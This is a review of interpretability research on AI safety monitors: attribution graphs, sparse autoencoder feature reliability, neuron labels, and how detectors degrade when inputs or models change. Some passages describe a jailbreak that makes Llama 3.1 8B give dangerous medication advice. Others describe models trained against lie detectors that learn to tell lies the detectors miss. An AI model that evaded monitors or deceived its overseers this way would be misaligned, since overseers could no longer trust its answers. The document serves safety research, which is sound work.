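Error nodes can account for much of the effect, as in the worked example. Wagle and colleagues compared their replacement model's predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of difference that is zero when the predictions are identical. It averaged 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. They conclude that error nodes are necessary. The result also means their transcoder features alone were a very poor substitute for the model, and the close match with error nodes came from adding back everything the transcoders had missed.

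Graphs also leave out smaller contributions. The contributions that Mazur and colleagues traced missed the target's actual value by a median of 20 percent for FLUX.1[dev] and 43 percent for Stable Diffusion. The second figure is higher partly because Stable Diffusion's features are weak, so a small gap is a larger percentage. The researchers also switched off sources one at a time in the original models. The graphs predicted the order of the effects only moderately well, with median rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.57 (1 is a perfect match).

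Then somebody has to interpret the graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B usually contains 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. CRV avoids this work by reducing each graph to statistics, but loses most of the explanation. An operator who receives a warning learns only that the graph resembled those of earlier mistakes, and still has to read it to find out what went wrong.

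### Automating the interpretation

Birardi, of Orma Lab, and Paulo, of the research group EleutherAI, replaced most of the manual work with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, and the software records where each feature fires most strongly. A feature that always fires on "Texas" goes into a Texas group. One that fires on whichever word comes just before "capital" goes into a group for saying "capital".

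On the question about Dallas, this method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. About 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through those groups, leaving almost half unexplained. For a published human grouping of 21 features, the figure was 30 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the groups did what their names suggested. They weakened the groups for one fact, strengthened those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For comparison, they did the same with random features from the same layers and with the most influential features in the graph. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended.

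| Type of fact | Swaps | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The comparison with influential features rules out the possibility that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. In a smaller test with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 other states and the human ones for 38. The method was much less reliable for painters. All four tests also used simple facts with known intermediate steps, which an auditor investigating a suspicious answer would not usually know in advance.

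In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce automated the whole process, from drawing a graph to describing it. Their graphs use individual neurons instead of transcoder features. The software groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's behaviour.

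For eight groups of neurons from the Dallas question, a human expert's descriptions and the software's descriptions predicted what the neurons responded to about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The software did better at describing the neurons' effects on the output, scoring 0.81 to the expert's 0.65. But it had an advantage, because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one that scored best.

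Researchers can also read connections directly from the weights. In the edge formula, only the source's strength depends on the prompt, so they can calculate dₛ · wₜ for every pair of features without running the model. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, develops this idea into a method called WeightLens. It looks for unusually strong connections, uses them to predict which words activate a feature, and tests those predictions by running the model on the words.

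The resulting descriptions were at least as good as those from existing methods for features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For the many features that do depend on context, the weights can be misleading, because a strong connection has no effect if the source feature never fires in the relevant context. The team's other method, CircuitLens, therefore runs the model on real text and traces which earlier words activated a feature through each attention head. This recovers some of the information that a graph of features leaves out, but it still doesn't explain what determines the strength of attention.

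### Explaining jailbreaks

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about medication. They drew graphs for about 150 versions of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The original prompt produced harmful advice in 28 percent of responses.

Switching off one group of 13 neurons, which the software had labelled "pills safety redirect", raised that figure to 88 percent, although about a fifth of the responses became incoherent. Doubling the activation of a group that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent, and switching that group off lowered it to 12 percent.

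This is good evidence about why one jailbreak works, but much weaker evidence that circuit tracing can detect jailbreaks. The contributions of these two groups correlated with the attack's success rate at −0.70 and 0.71 across versions of the prompt, but the researchers had used the same versions to form the groups. They did not test whether either group could identify other jailbreaks. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) also uses circuit tracing for explanation, to study how a language model decides whether code contains a security flaw. The language model is the detector in that study, and the graphs help researchers examine its decisions.

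Wagle and colleagues, from the University of South Dakota and Yangzhou University, tried to find a general sign of a successful jailbreak. They compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts to Llama-2-7B-chat, each with a harmless request and an attempted attack. Their most promising measure was "path rerouting", the average of

|A(attack) − A(harmless)| ÷ A(harmless)

over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, where A is the product of the edge weights along a path. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has a value of 0.2. If the attack lowers the second weight to 0.1, the value falls to 0.05 and the rerouting score is 0.75.

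Rerouting had a correlation of 0.46 with an attack's success. The number of features that became much weaker during an attack had almost no correlation with success, so watching for safety features to weaken may not be a reliable way to detect jailbreaks. But only four attacks succeeded, and rerouting was the only one of four measures that was significantly related to success. A cut-off of 0.8 perfectly separated successes from failures among 11 attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

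Switching off the three features that had emerged most strongly in each successful attack did not make the model refuse any of the four requests. The influence may have been spread over many more features, or the graphs may have identified the wrong ones.

The measure then failed on 500 new pairs in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. The two graphs in each pair had almost no nodes in common, so there were no shared paths to compare and every pair scored zero, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded. A real monitor would face a similar problem, because users do not supply a harmless version of each attack. Wagle and colleagues suggest comparing each prompt with a range of harmless ones instead, but leave that to future work.

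## Do the features mean what their labels say?

A feature's label is usually a fair description of the texts that activate the feature most strongly. It is much less reliable for predicting where the feature will fail to activate, which matters most for monitoring. SAEs can also have well-labeled features and good test scores without recovering most of the concepts in their data. People read attribution graphs through the same kind of labels, so in circuit tracing, too, the labels can't be relied on to predict where features will fail to activate, at the least.

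### How labels get their scores

The usual method of scoring labels has a blind spot. Korznikov and colleagues used a fairly standard version of it on 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 of the texts on which the feature fired most strongly. The researchers then tested the label on 50 texts on which the feature fired at various strengths and 50 random texts on which it did not fire. A separate GPT-4o-mini model, given only the label, predicted which texts would make the feature fire. The label's score was the share of texts the model classified correctly.

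Suppose a feature fires on only half of all requests for help with weapons, and one text in 1,000 is such a request. The 50 texts on which the feature fires are all weapons requests, so they match the label. Only about one random text in 2,000 is a request the feature misses, so there is a 2.5 percent chance that the other 50 texts include at least one. The label would usually get a perfect score, even though a monitor using this feature would miss half the requests.

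Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this failure directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. One of the researchers worked independently, and the others were from the Harker School and Stanford University. A feature's sensitivity is the chance that it fires on new texts similar to those that normally activate it. The researchers showed a language model 15 short passages on which a feature had fired, asked it for ten new passages with the same property, and counted how many made the feature fire. They left the label out of the prompt so that a bad label could not cause a low score.

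The study examined a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Most features did well, but of 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, checked 62 passages that had failed to activate the relevant feature. They judged 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated the feature. This suggests that the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the passages.

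About 6 percent of well-labelled features missed half their targets, but the test left out the features that matter most for unusual dangers. A feature qualified only if it had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text and kept firing when the researchers shortened those examples. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled qualified. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared, which is a problem because a larger dictionary is the obvious remedy when a concept has no feature.

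Labels also leave out what a feature does to the model's output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) of Peking University used the weights to calculate which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. They counted a feature as semantic if its top words formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed. Switching off features that passed nearly always changed the score of the expected word more than switching off comparable features that failed.

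The one-quarter figure depends on where Liu and Deng set their cut-offs, and a feature that fails may have a different effect, such as changing which earlier words the model attends to. This problem is more serious for steering and for interpreting attribution graphs than for detection, because a detector only needs a feature that fires at the right times.

### Known concepts and random dictionaries

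Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against it. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by making artificial activations. Each had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 directions, drawn from a known set of 3,200. They gave the SAEs every advantage, with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. To see whether an SAE had found a true direction f, they calculated

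recovery(f) = the highest cosine similarity between f and any direction in the dictionary

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

In the easier version, where every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9 percent. The researchers think its strict limit left less room for alternative solutions.

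In the harder version, which was more like real text, some directions were active in one sample in 16 and others in only one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common directions.

This is because training minimises the SAE's average error, so a concept matters in proportion to how often it appears. If ignoring a concept adds an error of 1 each time, ignoring one that appears on one token in 20 adds 0.05 to the average error, while ignoring one that appears on one token in a million adds 0.000001, or 50,000 times less. Describing punctuation slightly better will therefore reduce the average error more than representing a rare nerve agent at all, and the SAE's overall score would barely change if the nerve agent were left out.

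The second part of the study used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to compare fully trained SAEs with three versions in which one component could learn little or nothing. In the first, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In the second, each direction could move only slightly from its random start, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

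These are the main results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | Trained SAE | Best partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, for example, while checking that its answer for the language Parisians speak is still French. Some of the partly random features also had sensible labels, such as words for kindness and other good traits. With 73,728 features in the dictionary, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The researchers note that SAEs can even find features in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

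The table makes the random versions look somewhat better than they are, because its scores for them come from different versions. The classification score of 0.69 came from the SAE with fixed random directions, which explained only 57 percent of the variance and scored 0.55 on changing facts. The SAE with near-random directions produced the scores of 0.79 and 0.73 but scored only 0.66 on classification. Training evidently has some benefit, since across layers and models the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on changing facts.

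"Near-random" is also a looser restriction than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true concept at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that is enough to learn a good deal. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a concept, the classification score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the fact-changing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The results therefore seem to support the main conclusion that good scores on these tests do not establish that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

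### Splitting, absorption and instability

Labels can also mislead when SAEs divide a concept among several features. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. A "weapons" feature might be replaced by separate features for firearms, knives and explosives. A detector that uses only the firearms feature would then miss the other weapons, so its builder has to find all three features. Features becoming narrower as dictionaries grow is an indirect sign of splitting. Tian and colleagues excluded 51 percent of features in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79 percent in the one with a million, because the features fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Splitting is only one possible reason for that increase.

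Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists but misses some of the cases it should cover. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that fails to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Training encourages this. Suppose the direction for weapons is (1, 0) and the extra information that a weapon is a nerve agent is (0, 1). A text about nerve agents then has the activation (1, 1). Two separate features would each need a strength of 1 to reconstruct it, for a total of 2, while a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) would need a strength of only about 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the single feature, as does a limit on how many features may fire. The weapons feature then does not fire on nerve agents, which may be the weapons a monitor most needs to catch.

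Absorption could account for some of the 82 insensitive features, but the test may well have missed other cases. It used new passages that imitated texts on which a feature had fired. If a mathematics feature never fires on algebra, those texts contain no algebra and the imitations probably contain little, so the feature could score high on sensitivity despite the gap.

Instability means that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. For example, one might have a feature for explosives where the other has separate features for mining and terrorist attacks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. In Delisle and Tan's own, smaller SAEs, the share was between 44 and 68 percent.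 They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

Features can differ between training runs, so an auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous topic might find one after retraining the SAE. This instability may matter less for detectors that combine many features. Delisle and Tan cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of features from different runs cover much the same information even when the individual features do not match.

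### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan, both at the University of Chicago, found that the features that look most important can be the least reliable. In November 2026 they traced this to massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions of the activations and on a few tokens. These values often have little to do with what the text means, but they can put most of the variance along a single direction. In the middle layers of the models they studied, that direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance.

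An SAE can then get an excellent score by rebuilding one direction and doing a mediocre job on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

total error ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else

In GPT-2, w is about 0.97 and the SAEs missed about 14 percent of the remaining variance, so the total error was 0.03 × 0.14, or about 0.4 percent. The SAEs therefore appeared to explain 99.6 percent of the variance. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

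Massive activations also distort rankings of feature importance. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model's predictions become when each one is removed. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Suppose, for example, that the dominant direction is (1, 0). An SAE could rebuild it with one feature at a strength of 1. It could also use two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at a strength of 0.625, because their second components cancel and the sum is (1, 0). Removing the first of these features leaves (0.5, −0.375), and the unwanted second component can damage the model's predictions. The feature therefore looks important, although the pair was an arbitrary solution and a different run will find a different pair. An auditor who starts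 with the features that look most important in an affected model may spend most of their time on arbitrary ones like these.

Delisle and Tan fixed this problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Replacing a model's activations with the new SAEs' reconstructions also did up to 44 percent less damage to its predictions. In GPT-2, a penalty on total feature strength worked almost as well, because it favors the single feature in the example, with a strength of 1, over the pair, with a total strength of 1.25.

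The two Gemma 2 models the researchers tested did not have unreliable top features, which is reassuring for the many safety studies that use those models. But the correction did not much change the overall rate at which runs shared features, so massive activations only partly explain why features differ between runs.

### Better designs, or lower expectations

One answer to these criticisms is to improve the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange features in nested groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, the first and second together have to reconstruct it more accurately, and so on. The early features therefore need to cover broad concepts completely, which should make a specific feature less likely to replace a general one in cases where both apply.

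The Matryoshka design was one of the three that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' harder test. It found slightly more of the moderately common directions than the others but missed some of the most common ones. The test was poorly suited to showing the design's strengths, because the artificial concepts were independent of one another and so included no general and specific concepts for the nested groups to separate.

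A feature can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's true units. If a feature reliably fires on requests for nerve agents, a monitor can use it whether or not the model relies on that direction. Peng and colleagues' argument for using SAEs to find unexpected patterns also still holds, as long as somebody checks each pattern afterwards. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similarly practical shift by Anthropic's interpretability team, away from fully decomposing models and towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning.

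This defence works best for detectors that researchers can test on labelled examples, where linear probes are already strong. It helps less when an auditor is looking for a hidden goal. The auditor has no labelled examples and treats a feature called "deception" as evidence about what the model is doing, so the label has to be right.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested classifiers that used five features at once, because features may carry meaning in groups even if single ones do not. Fully trained SAEs still outperformed the best partly random versions by only 3 to 8 percent. They also point out that people label and steer features one at a time, so relying on groups would mean losing much of what made SAEs attractive.

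They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not conclude that SAEs have failed. They suggest that any new design should clearly outperform the partly random versions. This is a fair reading of the experiments on real models, where the trained SAEs may have learned more than the tests could detect. It is less convincing for the artificial data, because the researchers knew the right answers and most of the SAEs did not find them.

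### The return to neurons

All of these problems come from training a second network to describe the first. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the second network may be unnecessary because a model's own neurons are easier to understand than most people had assumed.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Some neurons seem to have unrelated jobs only because their original job expanded in small steps. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on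 what counts as one job.

The estimate has attracted scepticism. Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The blogger inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent figure with a labelling study.

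Goodfire has since published more systematic evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles.

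The 95 percent figure comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text, so it has the same weakness as the scores for SAE labels. It shows that a description fits the passages that activate the neuron, but gives little indication of how many similar passages the neuron misses.

A neuron's label can also mislead by leaving out what the neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it look unrelated, and its automatic description doesn't mention the name, so the neuron makes sense only to someone who also looks at its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap also found that getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts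 related to the fact, so an investigator can still interpret them, but may need to find a lot of them.

If neurons are a good enough unit, detection would be simpler. Nobody would need to train a dictionary, so researchers could examine a newly released open model straight away. There would also be no reconstruction error that could hide information. Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same neurons, whereas SAE features can change between training runs. An auditor could compare each neuron before and after further training, as Shone and Dunlap did to help find hidden behaviours in altered models.

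The gain in accuracy looks smaller. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activated them and their effects on the output, without using labelled examples of harm. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They would be most useful for detecting dangers for which nobody has collected examples, which is also where SAEs are supposed to be most useful.

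There are also far too many neurons for a person to inspect. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token. A monitor would have to track a few chosen in advance, and that choice would again depend on their labels. Repeating Tian and colleagues' test on neurons would help show how often those labels can be trusted, especially if the new passages also included related cases missing from a neuron's own examples.

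## Do the detectors keep working when the data or the model changes?

Detectors often lose accuracy when conditions change, and the loss may go unnoticed until someone tests them again. Users may send inputs unlike the training data. A developer may retrain the model, so that the same text produces different activations. The developer may also use the detector during training, which can reward the model for answers that don't set it off. SAE features have shown no consistent advantage over linear probes in any of these situations, and they depend on a dictionary that can also go out of date.

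### New kinds of input

A good feature for an abstract concept should fire wherever the concept appears. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a standard set of questions about short passages, to find individual Gemma Scope features that separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, then tried those features on four other datasets. One consists of questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous, and another consists of questions about the result of an equation that may include a variable with no given value.

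On SQuAD itself, the best features were right about 80 percent of the time and a linear probe about 90 percent. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on the equations. Some features also did fairly well on the questions about famous people, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Some of the failures came from choosing the wrong features. In an earlier layer, the SAE had good features for the equations, the famous people and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD picked different ones. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. An auditor with examples from only one setting could therefore choose a poor feature even when the same SAE contains a better one.

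Mei and Ma tested a milder change, altering how requests were presented while keeping their meaning nearly the same. They trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They split 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts into 1,200 for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. They set each classifier's cut-off to flag at most 5 percent of the harmless tuning prompts, and kept it fixed while altering the test prompts in six ways. The table shows each AUROC, with the change from the unaltered prompts in brackets, and the share of classifications that changed.

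| Alteration | Gemma AUROC | Gemma verdicts changed | Llama AUROC | Llama verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | – | 0.919 | – |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.928 (−0.013) | 6.1% | 0.923 (+0.004) | 7.5% |
| Competing task added | 0.935 (−0.006) | 5.6% | 0.906 (−0.013) | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 0.926 (−0.015) | 6.6% | 0.915 (−0.004) | 7.8% |
| Formatting template | 0.935 (−0.006) | 8.0% | 0.915 (−0.004) | 6.9% |
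| Extra punctuation | 0.933 (−0.008) | 4.2% | 0.907 (−0.012) | 7.1% |
| Words swapped | 0.938 (−0.003) | 4.6% | 0.919 (0.000) | 5.5% |

The AUROC hardly moved, but up to one verdict in eleven changed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a verdict depends on whether a score is above the cut-off, so one can change without the other. For example, two harmless prompts might score 1 and 2 and two harmful ones 4 and 5, with a cut-off of 3. If a template adds 1.5 to every score, the AUROC is still 1.0, but one harmless prompt now scores 3.5 and causes a false alarm. Something similar happened in Gemma, where added text and templates tended to give both harmful and harmless prompts higher scores than small edits did.

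Even on unaltered test prompts, the classifiers wrongly flagged 11 of the 150 harmless prompts for Gemma (7.3 percent) and 9 for Llama (6.0 percent). Both rates are above the 5 percent target, but chance could explain the excess. The classifiers also missed 23 percent of harmful prompts for Gemma and 33 percent for Llama, which is more worrying. Adding 6,000 randomly chosen altered prompts to the training data barely changed the average AUROC on altered test prompts.

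The active features changed much more than the classifiers' scores did. In a separate test on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 27 SAEs, the features active before and after adding text or a template overlapped by only 36 to 39 percent. A classifier that uses hundreds of features, like the two that Mei and Ma trained, probably handles such changes better than a rule that relies on one or two.

Mei and Ma did not train a linear probe on raw activations, so their results don't show whether one would have been steadier.

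### A retrained model

An SAE learns its dictionary from one version of a model. If retraining shifts the model's activations slightly, the SAE's thresholds can turn that shift into a large change in feature strength. For example, a feature with encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.7 would fire on the activation (1.1, 1.4), which scores 1.78. If retraining moves that activation to (1.2, 1.2), the score drops to 1.68 and the feature's strength falls to zero, although the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The score of a linear probe with the same weights would fall by only 0.1, but that could still move a borderline case across the probe's cut-off. Retraining may also teach the model concepts for which the old dictionary has no feature.

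In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured how far features drift. Chopra, an independent researcher, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and ran Google's existing SAEs on all of them. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models for an SAE with about 262,000 features.

| Further training | Layer 7, raw activations | Layer 7, SAE features | Layer 22, raw activations | Layer 22, SAE features |
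|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The contrast may make SAEs look weaker than they are, because a few very large values shared by most activations can keep raw similarity high even when the other values have changed. The drift also may not affect the features a detector uses, and Chopra did not test a detector.

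Measurements of reconstruction error are more reassuring. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) took SAEs trained on models before chat training and applied them to the chat versions. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE explained 60.9 percent of the variance in activations, compared with 69.2 percent for an SAE trained on the chat version. Replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.10 with the base SAE and 0.08 with the chat SAE.

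Those figures exclude extremely large activations, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. When the researchers included them, the base SAE explained only 32.2 percent of the variance. The SAEs also failed to transfer in the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training.

SAEs mostly transferred well in later models. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. They speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features fire and adds a few new ones that matter less for predicting the next token. In the 2-billion-parameter version, Farrell and colleagues measured an added loss of 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* reports good transfer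 in a diffusion language model at every layer tested except the deepest. Chopra's features also drifted most in the deepest of the three layers tested, so detectors that read late layers may need more frequent checks.

Developers also shrink models by pruning, which sets some of their weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes tests of an existing SAE on Gemma 3 1B after half of the model's weights were pruned. The share of variance that the SAE failed to explain rose from 1.1 to 2.4 percent with a pruning method called Wanda, and to 7.7 percent when the researchers removed the smallest weights. Removing the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so some features that a monitor relied on might stop firing.

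These reconstruction scores don't show whether a safety detector would still work, because losing a rare feature may barely change an average over ordinary text.

Refitting an SAE can take much less data than training a new one. Kissane and colleagues refitted their Mistral SAE to the chat model's activations on 5 million tokens of general text, whereas training a new one took 800 million. With extreme activations included, the refitted SAE explained 65.4 percent of the variance and the new one explained 69.4 percent. Larger changes require more training. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting from a smaller model's SAE can halve the training needed for a larger model's SAE. In either case, someone still has to check that the old labels and cut-offs apply to the new features.

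Linear probes go out of date too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on raw activations from two open models, then updated the models in 12 ways without retraining the probes. The probes' tasks were to detect harmful prompts, personal data, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish requests a model should refuse from similar but safe ones. Storing the models' weights less precisely to save memory did little harm to the probes' performance. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9 percent of those cases.

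Further training did much more damage. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases. When Duan combined LoRA with less precise weights, it fell by that much in 54 percent. About one in seven of the retrained cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. Probes for harmful prompts had a median AUROC loss of only 0.024 across all updates, but the median share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

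Most of the information was still in the new models' activations, but it was encoded differently. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. With this map, the old probes regained at least half of their lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair. That is a low standard for recovery, but harmful-prompt probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. The same map might also let researchers use an old SAE to interpret a new model, although Duan tested only linear probes.

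### Rewarding a model for passing

Using a lie detector in training is meant to make a model more honest, but the model may instead learn to tell lies that the detector misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI studied when each happens. They built about 65,000 examples in which a model knows something awkward, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

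They imagined cheap reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector warns them, in which case a more careful reviewer checks the answer. An unnoticed lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a caught lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average reward for lying falls below the reward for honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. If a model still lies beyond that point, it must gain by choosing lies the detector is likely to miss.

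Many of the models trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector. In this method, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover which lies the detector misses. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of the lies in the training data, the trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. In one run with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, the trained model lied in only 8 percent of its answers, compared with about 22 percent for the original Llama.

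Cundy and Gleave think GRPO's separate reward model may explain part of this sharp change, but probably not all of it. The reward model learned from the reviewers' choices how to score answers. An accurate detector leaves few unnoticed lies in the data, so the reward model has little chance to learn what they have in common. A reward model trained on more informative data led to more deception at the same detector accuracy, which suggests that better reward models may require better detectors.

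Two other training choices made the model more honest. One was a stronger penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, which was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. The other was DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it has no chance to experiment. DPO kept deception below 25 percent with realistic detectors.

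Evasion was sometimes only partial. In one deceptive model, nearly all the answers scored below the detector's cut-off, but many still scored well above truthful ones. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

All the detectors used in training were linear probes on raw activations. When such a probe caught more than 99 percent of lies, its false positive rate was above 10 percent. The researchers also built a detector from 1,598 SAE features whose labels mentioned lying, deceit or similar ideas, but did not train a model against it. On the same data, its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the linear probe, and it also did worse when both had only 300 labelled examples. The SAE detector may have done worse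 because the researchers chose its features by their labels, and features labelled "deception" often fail to fire on lies.

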